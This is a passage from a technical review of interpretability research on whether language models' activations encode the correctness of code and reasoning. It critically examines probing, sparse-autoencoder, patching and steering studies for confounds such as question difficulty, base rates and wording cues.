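The rewrites made almost no difference, which Ribeiro and colleagues take as a sign that the direction does not depend on surface features. But they rewrote only the faulty programs, and a stricter control would rewrite the correct ones too. The result is also some evidence that authorship does not fully explain the earlier findings, because the rewrites introduced a difference in authorship without bringing the direction any closer to the one built from failed attempts. However, renaming variables may change too little of the style for this to be a strong test.

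### Whether there is a general direction for correctness

Whether a program is correct depends on the task as well as the code. One HumanEval problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers at even positions in a list. A program that adds up the odd numbers at odd positions fails, but it would be correct if the task said "odd positions" instead. For a single direction to represent correctness, a model would have to compare each program with its task and encode the result the same way for every kind of fault. The mutation results don't rule this out, but they show that a direction can be very good for detecting one kind of incorrect program and useless for another. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that a direction's identity depends on the configuration and the contrast as well as the model.

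To find concepts, a researcher could keep only the mutants that remove one idea, such as the correction for an overlap, from programs for many different tasks. The contrast would then concern that idea, which may be more useful than averaging over 20 kinds of fault. This would work only for ideas the researcher already knows, so it could check a method of concept discovery but not replace one.

A model's repairs to its own code would provide more realistic pairs of failing and passing programs. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* aimed to compare activations before and after a repair. Qwen3-4B failed 266 of 444 tasks at the first attempt. With error messages and up to four more attempts, it solved only 20 of them, too few to estimate a direction.

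Coding agents, which edit software over many steps, produce far more examples. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded 79,480 edits by two models in real software projects and tested the code after each edit. They labelled each version by whether it parsed, passed every test, failed fewer tests than at the start, or broke a test that had passed. These labels help with partly correct patches, which a pass-or-fail label treats as complete failures. Probes reached AUROCs of up to 0.83 for passing every test and 0.84 for failing fewer tests.

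These scores pool different tasks, so differences in task difficulty could account for much of them. Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the code would pass several steps later. For one model, the AUROC fell as the gap grew but levelled off at about 0.52 on one benchmark and 0.60 on the other, even 50 steps ahead. They take the early part of this curve as evidence that the agent anticipates its future edits. A lasting signal of task difficulty would produce such a plateau. The agents also ran tests as they worked, so the activations may reflect test results the model had just read. Comparing the activations before and after an edit in the same attempt would at least hold the task constant.

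Test results apply to whole programs, so labels for individual lines need another source. *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to label each line as correct or incorrect, then compared how information flowed through the model that wrote the code as it produced each kind of line. These labels locate errors more precisely than test results do, but they depend on GPT-4o's judgment.

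### Sparse features read before any code exists

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for individual features instead of building a direction from pairs. Google's Gemma 2 2B wrote one program for each problem in MBPP, a set of about 1,000 basic Python problems, always choosing the most likely next token. Each prompt contained a description and three tests. They read the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote any code, and labelled it by whether the program passed all three tests.

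With one program per problem, this is an across-question contrast, so difficulty may account for whatever it finds.

From the sparse features at all 26 layers, they chose one that was stronger before correct programs and one that was stronger before incorrect programs. They report that the second feature detects errors reliably, with an F1 of 0.821. The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged programs that are wrong, with recall, the share of wrong programs that the feature flags:

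F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The feature's precision was 0.703 and its recall was 0.985. But 70.1% of the programs were incorrect, so calling every program incorrect would give a precision of 0.701, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.824, slightly higher than the feature's. The reported figures fit a test set of 388 programs, 272 of them incorrect, in which the feature flagged 381 as incorrect. Four of the seven it did not flag would also have been incorrect.

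The same check applies to the other scores.

| Model and prediction | Reported F1 | F1 from always giving the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, "incorrect" | 0.821 | 0.824 |
| Base model, "correct" | 0.504 | 0.460 |
| Chat version, "incorrect" | 0.772 | 0.762 |

Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model represents incorrect code as a detectable anomaly but has no matching representation of correct code. The base rates undermine this conclusion, because the feature for correct code improved on a constant answer by more than the feature for errors did. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on the base rate, was about 0.6 for both. The error feature's F1 rose to 0.986 when the model sampled more randomly. If random sampling made 97% of the programs fail, always predicting failure would do equally well.

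The prompt's activation can contain a lot of information about correctness even when a single feature predicts it poorly. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, a probe on the full activation at the same position reached an AUROC of 0.881 for a different model on LiveCodeBench, and 0.842 after prompt length was removed. This information, too, may be mostly about how difficult the problem is.

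To find out what the features represent, Tahimic and Cheng examined which output tokens each one makes more likely. They describe the feature for correct code as responding to formatting instead of meaning, so it often misclassified tidy but wrong programs as correct. The error feature made "None" and similar words more likely, along with unrelated words in other languages.

For steering, Tahimic and Cheng chose a different pair of features, each active much more often in one group than in the other. The feature for correct code also promoted formatting, such as spaces, tabs and comment marks. Adding it to the activations fixed 4.04% of the incorrect programs but broke 14.66% of the correct ones. These percentages fit 11 fixes among 272 programs and 17 breakages among 116, so the number of correct programs would have fallen from 116 to 110. Some fixes did change the logic, and one made a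 program count characters properly. They suggest steering only when the model is likely to be wrong, but their error feature flags nearly every program.

Steering also raised the share of the model's attention to the tests in the prompt by 14.6 percentage points, while attention to the description fell. The paper infers that successful programs depend more on the tests. A simpler reason for at least part of the change may be that the model needs the tests to find the function's name. In the paper's sample prompt, the name appears only in the tests, and a program that uses the wrong name fails all of them.

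In their last experiment, they changed the model's weights so that it could no longer write the steering feature for correct code into its activations. This broke 83.6% of the programs that had been correct, compared with 19.0% when they removed a control feature that did not distinguish correct from incorrect programs. The model therefore relies on the steering feature. But the damaged outputs were often comments or empty text instead of programs with faulty logic, which suggests that the model needs the feature to write code at all. The control came from the first layer, while the steering feature came from the sixteenth. A better control would be another feature from the sixteenth layer that is just as active when the model starts to write code, whether or not the code turns out to be correct.

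## Reasoning behaviours and wording that separate correct from incorrect solutions

Comparing correct and incorrect attempts can reveal only what differs between them. Researchers have looked for such differences by using language models to label behaviours in traces, such as checking a step or abandoning an approach, and comparing how often each occurs in correct and incorrect solutions. If a behaviour is more common in correct attempts and the model's activations represent it, the difference in mean activations between the two groups will include it. These behaviours are more general than concepts such as inclusion–exclusion, so the comparison could find them without finding the idea used to solve the problem.

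### Behaviours in correct traces

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 elements of reasoning drawn from cognitive science research. To compare people with models, the researchers gave the same 30 problems to 15 models and to paid participants, who thought aloud. GPT-4.1 scored each element in the resulting 1,346 human and 450 model traces as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2). The table shows average scores, adjusted for trace length.

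| Element | People, correct | People, incorrect | Models, correct | Models, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.76 |
| Reasoning forward from known facts | 1.64 | 0.78 | 1.80 | 1.25 |
| Focusing on relevant details | 1.29 | 0.78 | 1.64 | 1.05 |
| Verification | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

Most elements were more common in correct traces, for both people and models. The main exception was coherence, which fell sharply when people answered incorrectly but hardly changed when models did. Comparing correct and incorrect model traces would therefore show little difference in coherence.

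Verification was nearly three quarters less common in the models' incorrect traces than in their correct ones, but this may partly reflect the mix of problems. The models checked their work much less on case analyses, which had no single right answer, than on story problems, which had a definite one. If they also failed the case analyses more often, verification would be rarer in incorrect traces even if it had no effect on correctness. Judging from the averages, only about 90 of the 450 model traces were incorrect.

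The association can also reverse depending on the type of problem. In a larger collection of model traces, Li, Kargupta and colleagues found that backtracking was associated with failure on problems that have a fixed procedure, the opposite of the pattern in the table.

The order of behaviours may matter as well as their frequency. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used a theory that Alan Schoenfeld developed by watching people solve mathematical problems. GPT-5 assigned each sentence of a trace to one of eight types, such as planning, exploring (trying out tentative ideas), verifying or monitoring (commenting on how the work is going, such as noting that an approach is getting messy). On a test set, GPT-5 agreed with human labels for 86% of sentences.

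They then fitted a logistic regression to 500 traces from five reasoning models on olympiad-level problems to predict whether each answer was correct. The strongest positive predictor was moving from exploring to monitoring, with a coefficient of +0.41. The strongest negative predictor was the share of the trace spent exploring (−0.54), followed by moving from exploring straight to verifying (−0.45) or to an answer (−0.41). Li, Fan and colleagues infer that monitoring tends to follow exploring in successful solutions. But the regression had about 75 overlapping features, so the individual coefficients could change considerably with another sample.

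### How difficulty can produce these correlations

Both studies pooled traces from different problems, and models behave differently on hard problems than on easy ones. When Li, Fan and colleagues switched from olympiad to grade-school problems, the share of exploring fell from 11.6% to 3.5% in the reasoning mode of Qwen3-32B and from 9.2% to 6.9% in DeepSeek-R1. Models solve more of the easy problems, so a high share of exploring would predict failure even if exploring had no effect on the answer. Qwen3-32B's share of verification rose from 10.5% to 55.9% after the same switch, so difficulty could also make verification look more useful than it is.

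If a model checks its work more often on harder questions, difficulty has the opposite effect and makes checking look harmful. Take the earlier example of 100 easy questions that a model solves in 90% of attempts and 100 hard ones that it solves in 30%. Suppose it rechecks its work in 20% of attempts at easy questions and 70% of attempts at hard ones, whether or not the answer is correct. Across all questions, it then rechecks its work in 64% of incorrect attempts and 32.5% of correct ones.

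Pooling easy and hard questions can even hide a benefit. Suppose rechecking appears in 25% of correct attempts and 15% of incorrect ones on each easy question, and in 75% of correct attempts and 65% of incorrect ones on each hard question. In the pooled data, rechecking could still be more common in incorrect attempts (59%) than in correct ones (37.5%).

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 traces per question from ten models, on 300 mathematics problems and 198 science questions, for *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*. To remove differences between questions, they subtracted each question's average from every measure, including correctness, before computing correlations. For most models, traces in which a larger share of the text reviewed earlier work were still less likely to be correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern in mathematics.

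The share of steps in abandoned lines of reasoning predicted accuracy more consistently. A higher share went with lower accuracy in all ten models, in both mathematics and science. When Feng and colleagues removed the abandoned parts from incorrect traces, accuracy rose substantially. Abandoned attempts therefore seem to harm the reasoning that follows, and are not just a sign that the problem is hard for the model.

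### What training amplifies and what predicts success

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, asked whether the behaviours that distinguish reasoning models from ordinary ones are also those that predict correct answers. They collected 15,282 traces from 15 models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, some of which also took images as input. GPT-4o recorded whether each trace showed each of nine behaviours. For every behaviour b, they computed its lift:

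lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

Training for reasoning mainly amplified self-correction, hypothesis testing (considering alternatives) and voicing uncertainty. Self-correction appeared in roughly 21% to 55% of the reasoning models' traces, depending on the benchmark, compared with 3% to 15% for the other models. The other two behaviours showed similar gaps. The models differed little in confidence calibration, which GPT-4o recorded when the certainty a trace expressed matched the strength of its reasoning.

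The table shows lifts in percentage points, both across all the text models and within questions. The within-question lifts come from two versions of Qwen3-4B, which each attempted 250 mathematics problems eight times.

| Behaviour | All text models, pooled | Same question, reasoning version | Same question, ordinary version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | +12.4 | +26.7 | +7.8 |
| Hypothesis testing | +1.0 | +4.8 | +2.8 |
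| Voicing uncertainty | −13.9 | +0.6 | −9.4 |
| Confidence calibration | +79.6 | +30.5 | +51.8 |

When comparing the reasoning version's solutions to the same question, expressing uncertainty no longer predicted failure, and the lift for self-correction was more than twice the pooled figure. We would expect both changes if hard questions lead to more doubt and more correction. Difficulty may not explain all of the change, because the pooled column also covers other models and benchmarks.

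The positive result for self-correction can be consistent with Feng and colleagues' finding that reviewing is associated with failure, because the two measures differ. GPT-4o recorded only whether the model corrected itself at all in a trace, while a trace's share of reviewing grows each time the model goes back over its work. A model that fixes one mistake and moves on would show self-correction with little reviewing, while one that keeps rechecking its work would show a lot of reviewing and might never reach the right answer.

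Self-correction also requires an earlier mistake. Among traces in which GPT-4o had found a reasoning failure, those with self-correction were 39 percentage points more likely to end in the right answer. This makes self-correction hard to interpret when comparing correct and incorrect solutions, since it can indicate both that an attempt went wrong and that it recovered.

The result for confidence calibration is harder to trust. Text models were right in 99.6% of the traces with this label and 20.0% of those without it, a gap so large that the label may mostly reflect whether the answer was correct. GPT-4o had the correct answer when it labelled the traces, and a judge with that information will probably rate the reasoning behind a wrong answer as weak and any confidence in it as excessive.

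Nyandwi and colleagues reply that calibration tracks sound reasoning as well as correct answers. In the text models, calibration appeared in 95.9% of sound traces but only 3.4% of lucky guesses, where flawed reasoning led to the right answer. However, the same judge decided which traces were sound and which were lucky, so the comparison isn't an independent check. Repeating the labelling with the answers hidden would provide one.

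They also prompted the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B to use behaviours with high lift: matching its confidence to its reasoning, identifying the relevant framework and noticing missing information. This raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 84.8% to 90.6%. A prompt to express doubt at every step lowered accuracy to 80.2%. The first prompt raised the share of traces with calibrated confidence by only 3.4 points, but cut the share that expressed uncertainty from 55% to 34%. The improvement may therefore have come from less hesitation, or from something else the prompt changed.

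An outcome contrast could pick up these behaviours because the activations contain information about them. Linear probes on the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B detected the nine behaviours with AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.80 on held-out questions.

### Sparse features that respond to a few words

Behaviours often come with characteristic words. Self-correction often includes "wait" or "actually", and hypothesis testing includes "alternatively" or "suppose". A direction that seems to represent a behaviour may only detect these words. Ma, Liang and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are especially prone to this problem, and they tested features that appeared to represent reasoning.

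Their argument uses the simplified model described earlier, which combines a fixed word cue with a part that varies with how the reasoning is expressed. The sparsity penalty removes more of the varying part when that part is spread over more directions. With 100 directions, about 1% of its squared length remains. With 400, a typical coefficient is 0.05, so the cut-off of 0.2 is four standard deviations away and less than 0.001% remains. Ma, Liang and colleagues prove a related result for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients.

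The argument depends on the model representing reasoning as variation that averages to zero, which in effect gives reasoning no stable direction of its own. A difference of means would lose this variation too, even though it has no sparsity penalty. If a concept had a stable direction as strong as the word cue, the autoencoder would keep it just as easily. The argument therefore explains why an autoencoder would keep word cues over scattered variation, but not why it would keep them over a concept vector.

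The experiments covered 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, across six models. For each combination, the researchers selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning traces from general web text. They then found the words and short phrases that most strongly activated each feature in the reasoning traces and inserted a few of them into the web text. They tried several methods, such as putting three words at the start, scattering them through the passage, or inserting them along with the words that usually precede them.

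They measured the increase in activation with Cohen's d and classified each feature by its strongest response to any of the methods. Depending on the configuration, 45% to 90% of the features responded, counting effects as weak as d = 0.2. In the 14 configurations that used the three main models, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect, with d of at least 0.8. A large d doesn't mean the inserted words activated a feature as strongly as real reasoning does. If a feature barely activates on web text, a small increase can be large compared with its usual variation.

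For features that did not respond to inserted words, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro search for counterexamples.

1. Gemini looked at the words and reasoning samples that activated the feature, and proposed what pattern it detects.
2. It wrote passages that fit the pattern but contain no reasoning. A passage counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature at more than half of its maximum on the original samples.
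3. It paraphrased the samples that activated the feature most, keeping the reasoning but changing the wording. A paraphrase counted if activation fell below 5% of that maximum.
4. It repeated the process for up to ten rounds, stopping early once it had three counterexamples of each kind, and then gave a verdict.

Gemini judged none of the 248 features it examined to be genuine reasoning features. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". The paraphrases are more persuasive evidence, because a feature that represents a line of reasoning should still respond when the wording changes. But the test is very demanding, since Gemini could keep trying until it found exceptions. Before drawing strong conclusions from the result, we would need to know how often a feature already known to represent something abstract passes the same test.

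Ma, Liang and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with three of the features. None improved its accuracy, and one lowered its score on graduate-level science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%. They used only one steering strength, twice the feature's maximum activation, so weaker steering might have had a different effect. They limit their conclusion to single features chosen by this kind of contrast, and acknowledge that reasoning could be spread over many features or mixed with word cues in a single feature.

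### Wording in correct and incorrect attempts

The range of 45% to 90% doesn't apply directly to outcome contrasts. Reasoning traces and web pages differ greatly in vocabulary, so a feature for "let's" or "wait" can separate them easily. But correct and incorrect attempts by one model at the same question share most of their vocabulary and style. If "wait" is equally common in both, a difference of means will cancel it.

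The underlying problem remains when some wording correlates with the outcome. Self-correction was more common in the correct attempts at a question, so the words that signal it probably were too. The text classifier that matched Kirin's probe on logic questions, and the formatting features that Tahimic and Cheng found for correct code, suggest that such cues exist. Averaging over questions also dilutes an idea that helps with only a few of them, which favours cues that recur across many.

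### Labelling a behaviour instead of an outcome

A researcher can look for a direction for a particular behaviour by labelling where it occurs, regardless of whether the answer was right. One long trace may then supply many examples, each tied to a known point in the text. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this for backtracking. They studied the reasoning model R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the base model it was trained from.

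GPT-4o marked the sentences where the reasoning model began to backtrack in 300 of the model's traces. The researchers averaged the activations about 8 to 13 tokens before these sentences and subtracted the average over the whole set to get a direction. The model had not yet written "wait" at that point, so the direction couldn't simply record that word, but it could still reflect the wording that usually comes before backtracking. It may also partly reflect problem difficulty, because the averages pool different problems and hard problems may provoke more backtracking.

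Running the base model and the reasoning model on the same traces gave one direction from each. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, far higher than unrelated directions would have. Adding either direction to the reasoning model's activations made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but neither had this effect on the base model. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represented something relevant to backtracking, and that the reasoning model learned to use it during training.

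In control tests, random noise and directions built from deduction steps or restatements of the problem increased backtracking words slightly, but much less than the backtracking direction did. To check whether the backtracking direction directly promotes certain words, the researchers multiplied it by the matrix that turns final activations into scores for the next token. The direction from the base model didn't raise the scores for "wait" or "but", so its effect on those words must pass through later layers.

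The direction worked less well as a detector. Activations had a positive component along it throughout the text, and the model sometimes backtracked where this component was absent or carried on where it was present. Ward and colleagues suspect the direction is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. In a blog post about the work, Ward, Lin and colleagues add that they don't know what concept it represents, or whether it represents a single concept. They tested whether it represented uncertainty, but the results were inconclusive.

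## Testing whether a direction is a reasoning concept

As with the backtracking direction, it can be hard to tell what a direction built from correct and incorrect solutions represents. It may predict a model's answers, or even improve them, without representing an idea. Suppose a researcher samples branches from many counting problems, subtracts the average activation of the failed branches from that of the correct ones, and suspects that the result is a direction for inclusion–exclusion. Five tests would help check this.

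| Test | What the direction should do | What failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction within questions | Separate attempts at the same problem that use the idea from attempts that don't | It tracks question difficulty |
| Comparison with the text | Do this better than a classifier that reads only the words | It tracks characteristic wording |
| Selective transfer | Work on new problems that need the idea, but not on others | It tracks a topic, or something general such as confidence |
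| Intervention | Change how often the model corrects for overlaps, unlike random directions of the same length | The model doesn't use it |
| Teaching | Pick out examples from which a learner can solve new problems | It contains nothing worth learning |

### Applying the tests to inclusion–exclusion

The within-question test needs labels for whether each attempt uses the idea, as well as whether it succeeds. Of the four attempts at the counting problem, an inclusion–exclusion direction should score the sound attempt and the one with the subtraction slip highest, unlike a direction for correctness or confidence. A person or another model would have to read the attempts and label which ones use the idea. Nobody can do that for an unknown concept, so the researcher would have to predict success instead.

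The comparison with a text classifier is harder to interpret. An activation depends only on the text so far, so a good enough reader could in principle work out everything in it from the words. Beating a weak classifier therefore proves little. A direction may still be useful if a strong classifier beats it, since a solution can state the idea outright, as in "subtract the 9 counted twice". Rewriting the solutions is a more direct test. The score should stay high if that sentence becomes "the multiples of 10 are on both lists, so drop one copy of each", but a passage that contains "both" and "overlap" without correcting for anything should still score low.

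The transfer test needs problems that share the idea with the original ones but little else. Examples are finding the number of pupils who take French or German, the probability that at least one of two events happens, and the floor area that two overlapping rugs cover. The test also needs problems that look similar but don't require the idea, such as counting the numbers below 100 that end in 1 or 3. These two groups don't overlap, so adding their sizes is enough.

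Intervention allows the most specific prediction. If the model has just written that 49 of the integers are divisible by 2 and 19 by 5, adding the direction should make it account for the overlap more often, and subtracting the direction should make it do so less often. When subtraction causes a wrong answer, that answer should usually be 31, which results from ignoring the overlap. A random direction might also lower accuracy, but there is no reason to expect 31 to be an especially common wrong answer.

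Luck alone would give the direction a larger effect than each of 19 random directions of the same length one time in twenty. But most random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions point where real activations hardly vary, so they may be too weak a comparison. A better control is to shuffle the "correct" and "incorrect" labels among the attempts at each question, build a new direction from the shuffled labels in the same way, and scale it to the same length.

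A good score on the prediction tests can't replace the intervention. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found that the distance between the two groups' activations explained only 0.2% of the variation in how well steering worked. Similarly, as earlier sections described, steering didn't consistently help Kirin's looped model, and using Tahimic and Cheng's feature for correct code broke more programs than it fixed.

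Steering with a direction may have little effect even if the direction represents a real mathematical concept. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) describes steering two reasoning models with vectors for 53 mathematical concepts, on questions such as "How many seconds are in a week?" Subtracting a concept vector lowered a judge's rating by 0.18, compared with 0.11 for random control directions, and the judge detected no effect from adding one. The paper calls steering "at best a weak validation" of such vectors. It suggests that mathematical concepts are rigid, whereas a text can always express an emotion more strongly. Most of the 53 concepts are also irrelevant to calculating the number of seconds in a week. A fairer test of an inclusion–exclusion direction would use problems where the model accounts for the overlap only some of the time.

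The researcher also has to fix the layer and the strength of the steering before the final test. *RealControlBench* (2026) builds a direction from 160 problems in the MATH-500 benchmark, chooses the settings on 60 others, and tests them unchanged on the remaining 280 and on two competitions. However, the positive examples are correct solutions by GPT-5.1 and the negative ones are the tested model's attempts, so the direction may partly represent which model wrote the solution.

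### Directions built for a single question

The largest intervention study so far is *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, by Houman Mehrafarin and Ioannis Konstas. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B 9,120 questions from 25 tasks in arithmetic, logic, common sense and other areas. Each model answered every question twice, once with written reasoning and once with only the answer.

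Mehrafarin and Konstas then used patching, which means replacing an activation in one run of a model with an activation from another run.

1. They saved the activation at every token of the written reasoning, at a late layer.
2. They started the direct-answer run again and put one of these activations in place of the one at the last token of the prompt.
3. If the model then gave the right answer, they labelled the saved activation "recovering". Otherwise they labelled it "failed".
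4. They repeated this for each saved activation.

On average, 17% of Llama's activations and 28% of Qwen's were labeled recovering. These labels are more precise than outcome labels because each one describes what a single activation does when the model uses it. Reasoning that ends in a wrong answer can still contain recovering activations.

Linear probes could tell the two kinds of activation apart on new questions from the same task, with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. Activations from early in the reasoning are more often recovering, so a probe might have learned only the position. To check this, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained new probes, which scored only 0.55 and 0.53. But the shuffling also broke any link between the labels and particular questions, and the AUROCs pool all the questions in a task,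 so some of the probes' success may come from recognising questions with many recovering activations.

The probes also transferred to other tasks, but less well. Between tasks of the same type, such as two logic tasks, the average AUROC was 0.71 for Llama and 0.67 for Qwen. Between tasks of different types it was 0.65 and 0.62. For Llama, transfer between arithmetic and the other types was especially weak, at 0.55 to 0.63. So the probes detect something that is partly general and partly specific to a type of reasoning.

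For each question, Mehrafarin and Konstas next computed

d = c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻

where c⁺ is the average of the question's recovering activations and c⁻ the average of its failed ones. They returned to the direct-answer run and rotated the activation at the last token of the prompt until it pointed along d, keeping its length the same. They did this once, before the model wrote anything. The table shows average accuracy over the 25 tasks.

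| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Written reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Direct answer, rotated towards the question's own d | 85% | 86% |
| Direct answer, rotated towards the question's own c⁻ | 9% | 16% |
| Direct answer, rotated towards the average d for the task | 46% | 50% |

With their own directions, the models did better than with written reasoning and used about 19 tokens per question instead of about 200. They also correctly answered 64% (Llama) and 70% (Qwen) of the questions they had got wrong in both ordinary runs. But the average direction for a task did not help overall, even on the questions used to compute it.

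### Whether these directions contain the answer

Each direction depends on labels that use the correct answer to a question, and Mehrafarin and Konstas tested the direction on that same question. The direction might therefore contain the answer, or something close to it, instead of a way to find the answer.

For example, suppose the correct answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", and patching makes the model say "yes" or "no" roughly at random. With more than a hundred activations to try, many would produce "yes" by luck. These would count as recovering, and their average could well make the model say "yes" again. Accuracy would then be close to 100%, even though nothing in the activations helps the model answer the question.

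The results on such tasks fit this explanation. In 22 of the 25 tasks, the model chose from a fixed set of options. In one of these, which asked whether a logical expression was true, both models reached 100% with their own directions, using only two or three tokens. When rotated towards the failed average, they got 7% and 13% right. A model that only lacked the relevant idea should have got about half right by guessing. The low scores suggest that the failed average pushes the model towards the wrong option, although some responses may have contained no readable answer, which also counts as wrong.

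The three tasks with numerical answers provide better evidence that the direction does more than trigger a stored answer, because a patch is much less likely to produce a particular number by luck than to produce "yes". On GSM8K, Llama's accuracy rose from 9% to 86%, about the same as with written reasoning, and the model wrote out short calculations. In one object-counting example, the model had to count a trumpet, four trombones and four other instruments. It answered 8 directly and 6 after reasoning. With the direction, it listed all the instruments and gave the correct total, 9.

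Even here, a direction may contain part of the solution. One GSM8K question says that Ali has $21 and receives half of Leila's $100. With the direction, Llama began by adding $21 and $50. The earlier written reasoning already included the calculation that half of $100 is $50, so an activation taken from it could have contained that result.

Changing the question after building the direction would help distinguish these possibilities. If the counting problem asked about integers below 200 instead of 100, the answer would be 80. A direction that helps the model use inclusion–exclusion should lead it to 80, while one that contains the old answer should lead it to 40. For multiple-choice questions, a researcher could label activations by whether they produce a particular wrong option. If the resulting direction makes the model choose that option as reliably as the original direction makes it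 choose the correct one, the procedure mostly transfers answers.

The failure of the average direction counts against a shared concept, because a concept should be useful for more than one question. But a full rotation replaces the original activation's direction, including whatever it contained about the current question, and a shared concept might help only when added to that information. Mehrafarin and Konstas tried smaller rotations towards the question-specific directions, but they report results for the average direction only with the full rotation.

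The average did help with two tasks. It raised accuracy on GSM8K from 9% to 32% for Llama and from 20% to 44% for Qwen, and had a similar effect on multi-step arithmetic. The direct prompt included an instruction not to show steps, so the average may have helped only by making the models write some working, which would be a useful behaviour that the questions share rather than a mathematical idea.

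So far, nobody has obtained these directions without the answers. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained a model to predict a question's direction from the prompt alone, but the predicted directions did not change accuracy.

### Error signatures in the flow of computation

A concept may depend on how several parts of the model work together, rather than show up as one fixed direction. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) studied this possibility in Llama 3.1 8B in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They replaced a component of every layer with a transcoder, so that the layer's computation passed through a small number of sparse features. For each step of a solution, they drew a graph of which features influenced one another and the output. They summarised the graph with measures such as the number of active features and the density of connections, and trained a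 classifier on these measures to predict whether the step was correct.

The experiments used logical expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K problems. Another model labeled each step, and a program also labeled the steps in the two synthetic sets. The table gives AUROCs for classifiers trained on one set and tested on another. The last row shows the best method that needed no training, which used the probabilities or scores the model gave to possible next tokens.

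| Trained on | Tested on logic | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Best method without training | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The classifiers did best on the kind of problem they were trained on, and mostly did worse than the simple methods on other kinds. Zhao and colleagues conclude that different kinds of reasoning fail in different ways inside the model. This makes a universal error detector less likely to work, but a concept such as inclusion–exclusion should matter only in some kinds of problem.

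Two checks make it less likely that difficulty or confidence fully explains the classifier's results. The classifier kept its advantage when the researchers compared only arithmetic expressions with the same number of operations. Its AUROC on arithmetic fell only from 0.92 to 0.90 when they removed a group of measures that included the entropy and the probability of the most likely token. The comparison with an ordinary probe is less convincing. The probe scored only 0.53 to 0.56, and its best layer for two of the three sets was the one that represents individual tokens before any processing. Sun and colleagues detected arithmetic errors far more accurately with probes, so this probe was probably a weak baseline.

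Zhao and colleagues also repaired two errors by changing single features. In the first, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the last 7. The graph contained a very active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model added 14 and 7 and got the right answer, 147. In the second, the model evaluated −(5 + 4 × 9) as −42. Strengthening a multiplication feature made it multiply 41 by −1 and get −41.

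In both cases the reasoning changed in a way that matched the feature's meaning, which is the kind of evidence an intervention should provide. But these are two selected examples, and Zhao and colleagues do not report what happened when they changed other features by the same amount. The first feature was also in the model's last layer, where only the choice of the next token remains, so changing it could only have made the model less likely to write a word such as "Multiply". Once the model wrote "Add" instead, the rest of the solution followed. The intervention is useful for finding where a solution branches, but it doesn't show that the feature represents knowledge of the order of operations.

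### Neurons that differ between correct and incorrect traces

In *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026) applied a within-question contrast to single neurons. They averaged each neuron's activation over each solution, then subtracted the average for incorrect solutions from the average for correct ones. They kept only neurons whose average was positive in one group and negative in the other, and chose the 50 with the largest differences. To steer Qwen3-1.7B, they added these differences to the neurons' activations at every token, but only when a separate classifier predicted from the prompt that the model would fail.

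The method raised accuracy by more than 13 percentage points on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. However, Dong and colleagues had set aside some problems for finding the neurons, so they tested the method on only 23 problems from 2024 and 22 from 2025.

| Version | AIME 2024, solved of 23 | AIME 2025, solved of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11 | 9 |
| Random neurons | 8 | 6 |
| Chosen neurons, always steering | 13 | 10 |
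| Chosen neurons, steering when failure seems likely | 14 | 12 |

The full method solved three more problems in each year. Steering random neurons solved three fewer, so the choice of neurons seems to matter. But random steering would give much the same result if the chosen neurons were just less harmful to disturb. Part of the gain also came from deciding when to steer, using a prediction from the prompt that probably reflects question difficulty.

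Other results suggest that chance played a large role. These scores came from greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most likely token, so a small disturbance can change everything it writes afterward. For a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, steering under greedy decoding added two correct answers on the 2024 problems and three on the 2025 problems. Dong and colleagues also ran this model four times with random sampling, and the total number of correct answers rose with steering from 56 to 57 out of 92 for 2024 and from 66 to 67 out of 88 for 2025. On a larger set of 150 AIME problems, the smaller model solved 79 with steering and 71 without it, again under greedy decoding.

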